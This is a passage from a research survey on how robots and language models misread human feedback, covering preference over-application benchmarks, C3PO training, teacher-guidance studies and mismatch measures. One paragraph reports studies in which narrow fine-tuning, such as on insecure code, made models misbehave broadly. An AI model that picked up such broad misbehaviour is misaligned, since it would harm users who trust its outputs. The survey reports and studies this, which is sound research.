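Another way to separate possible explanations is to change the scene. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything nearby. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person move objects until that movement is acceptable. In a simulated scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of their four models could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered.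 When the laptop moved instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, and two others linked the area to the laptop but made it too wide. The researchers provided all the examples themselves, so it isn't clear how well other people would choose what to move.

They also tested a conditional preference, that the robot should avoid the laptop only when it is carrying an open cup. They taught this by adding examples with a closed cup in which every position was equally good. The method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* learned to avoid the laptop with either cup, because its inputs don't include whether a cup is open. To learn when a correction doesn't apply, a learner needs both a feature that distinguishes those cases and examples of them.

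### Comments applied too widely

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A language model probably has the concepts "emoji" and "boss", but it still has to work out where the request applies. If it also stops using emojis in messages to the user's friends, it has understood the request but applied it too widely.

Their method, C3PO, turns one such comment into three sets of training prompts. Suppose the comment is that answers to specific Python questions should contain only code. GPT-4 writes prompts where the comment applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python. It also writes related prompts where the comment doesn't apply, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The third set comes from an existing collection and is unrelated to the comment, such as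 a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

Where the comment applies, the model revises its original answer to follow it, and training makes the revised answer more likely than the original. For the other two sets, training keeps the original answers. The loss is

L = L_prefer(applies) + λ₁ · L_copy(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_copy(looks related)

L_prefer is lower when the model favors the revised answers, L_copy is lower when it reproduces its old answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves existing behavior.

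Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 comments, half their own and half from GPT-4. They scored how much better the model followed each comment where it applied, and how much its answers changed where it didn't. The overall score is the average of the first number and 1 minus the second.

| Method | Improvement where the comment applies | Change where it doesn't | Overall |
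|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Training to copy revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Training to prefer revised answers, without the other prompts | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

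The model followed the comment best when the comment was in the prompt, but it also changed many answers it should have left alone. Asking it to reason first led to fewer of these unwanted changes but also made it follow the comment less well, so the overall score hardly changed. With C3PO, the model followed the comment somewhat less well than with the comment in the prompt, but made far fewer unwanted changes.

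However, GPT-4 decided where each comment applied and did most of the scoring. If it treats an email to the boss's own manager as unrelated to the comment, C3PO will train the model to keep using emojis in such emails, which is probably not what the user wanted. As with wrong augmented examples, the teacher never sees the training prompt that causes the mistake.

### Newer language models

Much stronger models still apply preferences too widely. Recent tests mostly concern assistants that store a user's preferences and reread them before each answer. These assistants must also decide how widely each preference applies, although their errors are not misreadings in the strict sense because storing preferences doesn't change the model itself.

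Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models profiles of users who liked things such as jokes, emojis or a nickname, then asked for formal messages to recipients such as banks and tax officials. The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences that didn't belong in the messages. One loan application greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, but it also left out half of the preferences that did belong, so it was no more discerning than the others. GPT-5.2 was best at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, applying 87% of the suitable ones and 41% of the unsuitable ones.

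Every model could recall the preferences perfectly, so memory wasn't the problem. In the models Yoon and colleagues compared, turning on reasoning increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences. An explicit instruction to be selective helped much more. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate of unsuitable use from 86% to 13% while lowering suitable use only from 89% to 85%, but GPT-5.2 still applied 22% of unsuitable preferences. *OP-Bench* (2026) finds that assistants also often retrieve stored information unrelated to the request and then rely on it too heavily.

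*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests preferences whose limits are less obvious. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, applied the preference in both answers in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs, and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%.

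In one pair of situations, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asks what to order. In the first, they can afford it, and in the second, they have only enough credit for the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 had to choose between prepared replies, it picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the urn in the second. When it wrote its own answer for the second, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later.

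A user that particular about coffee might agree, so the scores depend partly on where the researchers decided a preference stops applying. Another language model graded the answers, and Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which an answer offered both options without choosing. But the models often failed to act on distinctions they could make. When a model had picked the right prepared reply in both situations, it still used the preference in both of its own answers 72% to 92% of the time.

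Training a model on narrow examples can change it much more broadly. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews this research, beginning with Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated topics. Other researchers have produced similar effects by training on bad medical advice, and even training on outdated bird names unexpectedly changed a model's apparent identity. One proposed explanation is that a broad change of character is easier for the model to learn than a narrow exception.

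These examples weren't corrections from a teacher, but they suggest why a correction may need examples of where it doesn't apply. Some researchers argue that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and recommend mixing in ordinary examples, much as C3PO does. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because different graders can give the same answers substantially different scores, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

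## How misreadings are found and repaired

A misreading produces no error message. A user who bans emojis from emails to their boss may not discover that the learner has applied the ban elsewhere until a message to a friend comes out oddly stiff. To repair a misreading, someone has to notice it and trace it to its source, and then the learner or the teacher has to change. Most remedies also take some of the teacher's time.

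### Making the learning visible

Teachers who can't look inside a learner have to judge it by its behavior. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer when they watch a robot learn but don't teach it themselves, so their feedback can't affect what they see. The 34 participants from *Teaching is a Process* watched videos of a simulated cleaning robot and of a robot arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table. After each video, they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and described what they thought was going on.

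People's estimates were quite good on average. They rose as the robots improved, and people correctly judged that the cleaning robot learned faster early on and the arm learned faster later. Their explanations were less reliable. People credited the robots with goals, memories and plans, and only eight of their 1,105 statements mentioned anything like machine learning. In an earlier round of interviews, one inference was that the learner wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety.

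In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined these responses for mistakes about the robot's learning. Observers often took exploration for random movement or for a complete absence of learning. Some also overlooked gradual progress. When the robot made an error on its third attempt, one observer thought it had gained knowledge and then lost it. A teacher who believes this might tell the robot to try something else just as its current approach is starting to work.

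The mistake is understandable, because a reinforcement learner's estimates can change long before its behavior does. Suppose a robot takes the same ten-step route to an exit each time, and only the exit brings a reward. With a simple learning rule, the first success raises the value of only the last step. The second also raises the value of the step before it, and each later success reaches one step further back, so the value of the first step doesn't change until the tenth success.

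Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal called Insight to make these hidden changes visible:

Insight = average of |δ| over the last five steps

δ = r + γ · Q(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

Here δ is how much better or worse a step turned out than the robot had estimated. With their settings, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the first arrival at the exit gives a δ of 1 and an Insight of 0.2. On the second arrival, the last two steps have δ values of 0.095 and 0.9, so Insight is 0.199. The robot's route looks the same, but the signal shows that it is still learning. A display could present this to the teacher as an "aha" moment.

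In simulations with a cleaning robot, the signal was strongest in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot's rewards visibly increased, and it faded as the behavior settled. It was highest on average when the robot hit a vase. The robot soon learned to avoid vases, so its estimates for hitting them never became fully accurate, and each rare accident produced another large error.

No teacher has used Insight yet, and it would be of limited help with misreadings because it shows how much the robot's estimates are changing, but not whether they are changing for the right reason. A virtual dog learning to pace outside the house for praise would produce a strong Insight signal. If it kept pacing after the signal faded, the teacher would at least know that waiting wouldn't help.

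A similar idea made little difference in a test with human teachers. In *Is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning enhanced if the robot emotes its learning progress?* (Lycklama à Nijeholt, 2023), 61 people taught a small humanoid robot to turn its eyes red, green or blue on command. In one version, the robot expressed joy or distress when δ was large, and hope or fear when it predicted a large δ. In another, it also named the color it was hopeful or fearful about. These versions hardly changed the learning or the teachers' experience compared with a robot that showed no emotions, although the emotions affected how novel the robot seemed.

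The emotions could do little to improve teaching in this task, because people chose only which color to practice next. The program supplied the correct reward itself, so nobody could give feedback that the robot might misread. Chuang and colleagues' experiment with virtual dogs was a better test, and previewing how each response would change the dog's scores did not raise success rates. Displays like these require little from the teacher beyond attention, but the teacher still has to work out what to do differently.

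### Changing the teacher

A designer can also tell people how to teach a particular learner. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested this in four online experiments in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*. In the first, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognize a type of cartoon face. For example, a face was angry if it had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, whatever its other features. The robot kept track of every rule that fitted the examples and said "Not sure" about a face unless all those rules gave the same answer.

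Half of the people received no advice. The others got step-by-step instructions based on the method for teaching the mail filter with the fewest examples. They were to show an angry face, then another angry face with every irrelevant feature changed, and then several faces that each lacked just one of the required features.

| | No advice | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 80 |
| Taught the concept completely | 17 | 41 |
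| Did so with the fewest possible examples | 1 | 17 |
| Average accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

Without advice, many people changed one feature at a time. This would help a human learner, who might miss something if several features changed at once. But if 14 of the 16 features are irrelevant, this approach takes 14 examples to teach the robot what it could have learned from one.

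The instructions reduced the remaining error and also shortened the sessions. Many people still made mistakes without noticing. Of the 80 who had instructions, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed the instructions perfectly. The hardest part was producing the faces that weren't angry, because people had to remember which features they had already changed and put each one back.

In the second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz replaced the steps with general advice to vary the angry faces as much as possible and to make the other faces almost angry. This helped less than the steps did. For a concept with eight relevant features, people given this advice took slightly longer than people given none.

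General advice is useful when nobody knows the best way to teach a learner. In the last two experiments, people taught a program to recognize polar bears in photographs and a Greek letter drawn with a mouse. For the animal photographs, people advised to choose borderline examples had more accurate learners after the first few pictures, but learners taught with and without the advice both ended up close to perfect. For the letter, the advised group's learners were still more accurate at the end, and teaching them took less time.

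The polar bear example also shows that advice doesn't remove every false assumption about a learner. The instructions explained that the program looked at colors, and people sensibly chose other animals in the snow. But they also often chose a particular panda, which was a near miss for a person thinking in terms of bears but not for a program that compared only colors.

In the example with a threshold of 0.6, advice to choose borderline cases would lead a teacher to the safer, narrow pair. People seldom choose such examples without that advice. Cakmak and Thomaz cite an earlier experiment with a threshold task in which most people started at the two extremes and nobody started at the boundary.

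The instructions don't depend on the concept, so they have to be written only once for each learner. But they were unusually easy to follow in the first experiment, because the screen highlighted the relevant features and the program filled in the correct label. A teacher who can recognize an angry face but can't list what makes it angry would be unable to complete the second step.

Practice alone may not be enough. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 people used their phones to train a program to distinguish three similar objects, such as three spice jars. They took 30 photos of each object, tested the program on new photos, then retrained it from scratch, with the promise of a bonus if it did better.

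Some people misunderstood the learner. In the first round, 23 took photos that didn't vary in distance, angle, background or lighting, and a few said they were trying to be consistent. Others kept the label in view because they assumed the program would read it. Four also photographed what was inside the package. A person can tell that a jar labeled "cinnamon" and a heap of brown powder are the same product, but this program could use only their appearance.

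The tests often failed to expose these problems because people designed them with the same assumptions they had used in teaching. If someone always photographs a jar on the same kitchen counter, a program that relies on the counter will pass. Thirty people didn't vary their test photos at all. The 22 people who said they would change nothing averaged 0.98 out of 1 on their own tests, compared with about 0.75 across all participants.

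Most people kept the same approach in the second round. The only significant change was that fewer people varied the background, which probably made the program less robust. Ninety more photos doubled the work of teaching, but the average score stayed at 0.75. The researchers recorded whether people varied something but not how much, so they could have missed people who varied it more. The scores also came from each person's own photos, so they are a poor measure of how well the program would work elsewhere. Hong and colleagues suggest that the system should help people choose their test examples. It could, for instance, prompt them to photograph the jar in another room.

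Help inside the tool doesn't necessarily improve the learner either. Ramos and colleagues provided short training videos and an assistant in the teaching tool, which reduced frustration but did not improve the learner.

A designer can go further and train people to give feedback in the way the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) do this for comparisons in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They showed people the quantities that the assumed model uses, trained them to follow that model, or changed the wording of the question. All three interventions brought people's choices significantly closer to the assumed model.

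One objection is that this makes people adapt to the algorithm, when the point of teaching was to let them convey what they know in their own way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change how people express their preferences in a comparison, without changing the preferences themselves. That is a fair defense, and paid annotators already follow written guidelines for much the same reason.

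The case for training people to fit the assumed model is weaker if the model leaves out something they would naturally express. For example, someone trained to compare clips of a robot by partial return should rate steps toward its goal and steps away from it as equal, even though they can plainly see which are better. Their answers would fit the algorithm, but it would learn less from them about where the robot should go. Training is also impractical for people who rate a chatbot's replies in passing, so a designer who uses their ratings has to start from what they already mean by a thumbs-up.

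### Comparing what was meant with what was learned

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) ask the teacher to state each intention and check it against what the learner took from the lesson, which comes close to measuring misreading directly.

In their study, 150 people taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to sudoku. The teacher showed it three tokens at a time, which differed in color, shape and size. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colors taught it that colors should differ. The teacher also typed what they meant to teach, in at most ten words. The robot never saw this text. A language model matched it to a list of concepts, and another program calculated

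mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended / all concepts learned)

The mismatch was 1 if the robot learned nothing. It was also 1 if a teacher wanted to convey "large" but showed three small tokens, because the robot then learned "small". Simpler feedback, which shows only whether the robot learned something, would have indicated to this teacher that the lesson had worked.

The formula doesn't count intended concepts the robot failed to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to convey different shapes and different colors, but the robot learns only about colors. The formula gives a mismatch of 0, because the one concept learned was intended. Richter and colleagues report 0.5, the result of dividing by the number of intended concepts instead. A useful measure would probably report both kinds of mismatch, since unintended lessons and missed lessons need different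 corrections.

Each of three groups had up to 25 rounds and received different feedback on its teaching. People rated their own understanding and frustration from 1 to 5.

| Feedback to the teacher | Concepts taught, out of 13 | "I have a correct mental model" | "I was frustrated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the mismatch | 10.5 | 2.06 | 4.56 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 9.5 | 2.24 | 4.28 |
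| None | 8.9 | 2.28 | 4.48 |

The group with the mismatch score taught the most concepts. Its lead over the group without feedback was clearer than its lead over the group with simpler feedback, which only just reached significance on a one-sided test. Richter and colleagues suggest that the score helped because it didn't encourage people when the robot had learned the wrong thing. Yet most of the group were very frustrated, and the group did not report understanding the robot better, so people can apparently drop a bad approach without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

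All three groups had to type their intentions, so the study doesn't show how much effort this adds to teaching, or whether stating an intention helps in itself. The method also needs a complete list of the concepts the robot might learn. And the language model that matches the teacher's words to this list is also interpreting feedback, so it can misread the teacher too.

Other researchers have proposed ways to match teachers and learners but have not yet shown that these methods improve teaching. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert and colleagues analyzed 204 answers from the people who had watched the cleaning robot and the robot arm. They found five kinds of signal that people wanted to give: praise or blame, corrective advice, demonstrations, information, and deliberately holding back. Their framework, TOSS, connects these signals to their triggers and to the teacher's goals and overall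 strategy.

An interface with two buttons for praise and blame can carry only one or two of these signals. I-SABL can learn what a teacher's silence implies about the robot's last action, but it cannot receive a map of the room. Some people also suggested changing the robot or its surroundings, by adding a sensor for large objects, which might supply a missing concept, or by putting fewer vases in its way. With only the two buttons, such a teacher can give the learner only a poor substitute for what they wanted to convey.

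Still, none of the participants taught a robot. One researcher did most of the sorting of their answers, and colleagues reviewed it. The study is good evidence that people have more to say than most learners can receive. It doesn't show that a robot would learn better if it could receive all of it, and a wider choice of signals would also give a learner more to misinterpret.

Dallas and colleagues focus on timing, using a scale of "coupling" to describe how often a robot learns during teaching: never, once at the end, after each episode, or at every step. They propose recording when the robot updates and comparing this with when the teacher first sees a change.

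A learner can misread its teacher when the teacher misunderstands how it learns. Suppose a robot learns only after the session ends. The teacher demonstrates a movement, sees no improvement and repeats it four times. If the robot treats the five demonstrations as independent evidence, it may become far too certain about details that the teacher never meant to emphasize. A simple message such as "I will learn from this tonight" could prevent the problem.

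The scale itself is untested as a remedy. Dallas and colleagues applied it to studies that came from a single reference list and differed in much more than timing. They describe a pattern in which systems with a visible learning process gave teachers a better idea of how the robot learned, but often required more work, such as labeling data or answering the robot's questions.

### Letting the learner ask

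A learner can save the teacher effort by asking questions that take over the part of teaching people find hard. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest dividing the lesson about angry faces this way. The teacher would show the first two angry faces, which people usually managed well. The robot would then change one of the remaining features at a time and ask whether the face was still angry, so the teacher wouldn't have to remember which features they had already tried.

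With 16 features, of which two matter, this takes two examples and two questions. If the teacher gives only the first example, the robot has to ask about all 16 features. If the second example changes only half of the 14 irrelevant ones, nine questions remain. A little guidance for the teacher can therefore save many questions, although the paper proposes this combination without testing it.

Dallas and colleagues describe two robots that benefited from asking their teachers for input. Bıyık and colleagues' robot first learned from demonstrations and then asked people to compare possible behaviors. It learned a better model than from demonstrations alone, and its users were more satisfied. Hou and colleagues' robot asked for demonstrations at particular points while it was learning. This took less time and involved less repetition and mental workload than collecting every demonstration in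 advance. Asking also changed what information each robot got from its teacher, so the gains don't show how many misreadings the questions prevented.

To find a misreading, the learner should ask about a case where its possible interpretations disagree. After a teacher marks "turn" and "in" as important in "How do I turn in an assignment?", it could ask whether "When is it my turn to present?" is also about submission. A learner that ties each marked word to submission would predict yes, while one that only varies the original sentence would have little basis for predicting that. The teacher answers with an ordinary label, which takes about ten seconds.

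The risk-cost formula shows when a question like this is worth asking. Peng and colleagues' robot asks its owner whether a feature, such as the material of a mug, matters. If it matters to three owners in ten, a robot that assumes it never matters will misread 30% of owners. In Peng and colleagues' study, people answered correctly 79% of the time when the feature mattered, so asking would cut the misreadings to about 6%. If each misreading adds 0.05 to the risk, asking lowers the expected risk by about 0.012. If ten seconds of the teacher's time counts as 0.01 on the same scale, a ten-second question is just worth asking, but a fifteen-second one isn't.

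By this calculation, a learner should ask a few questions about the doubts that matter rather than confirm every guess. In Taneja and colleagues' experiment, for instance, one teacher spent most of their time approving replacement words. A learner could save some of that time by asking only about replacements that would change its predictions, as long as its predictions are already good enough to show which ones matter.

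A learner can also ask only about possibilities it can represent. A robot vacuum cleaner without a microphone might ask whether it should go faster or slower, but it won't ask whether it is too loud. Its owner would need a way to report the noise without being asked, and the robot would need a way to measure it.
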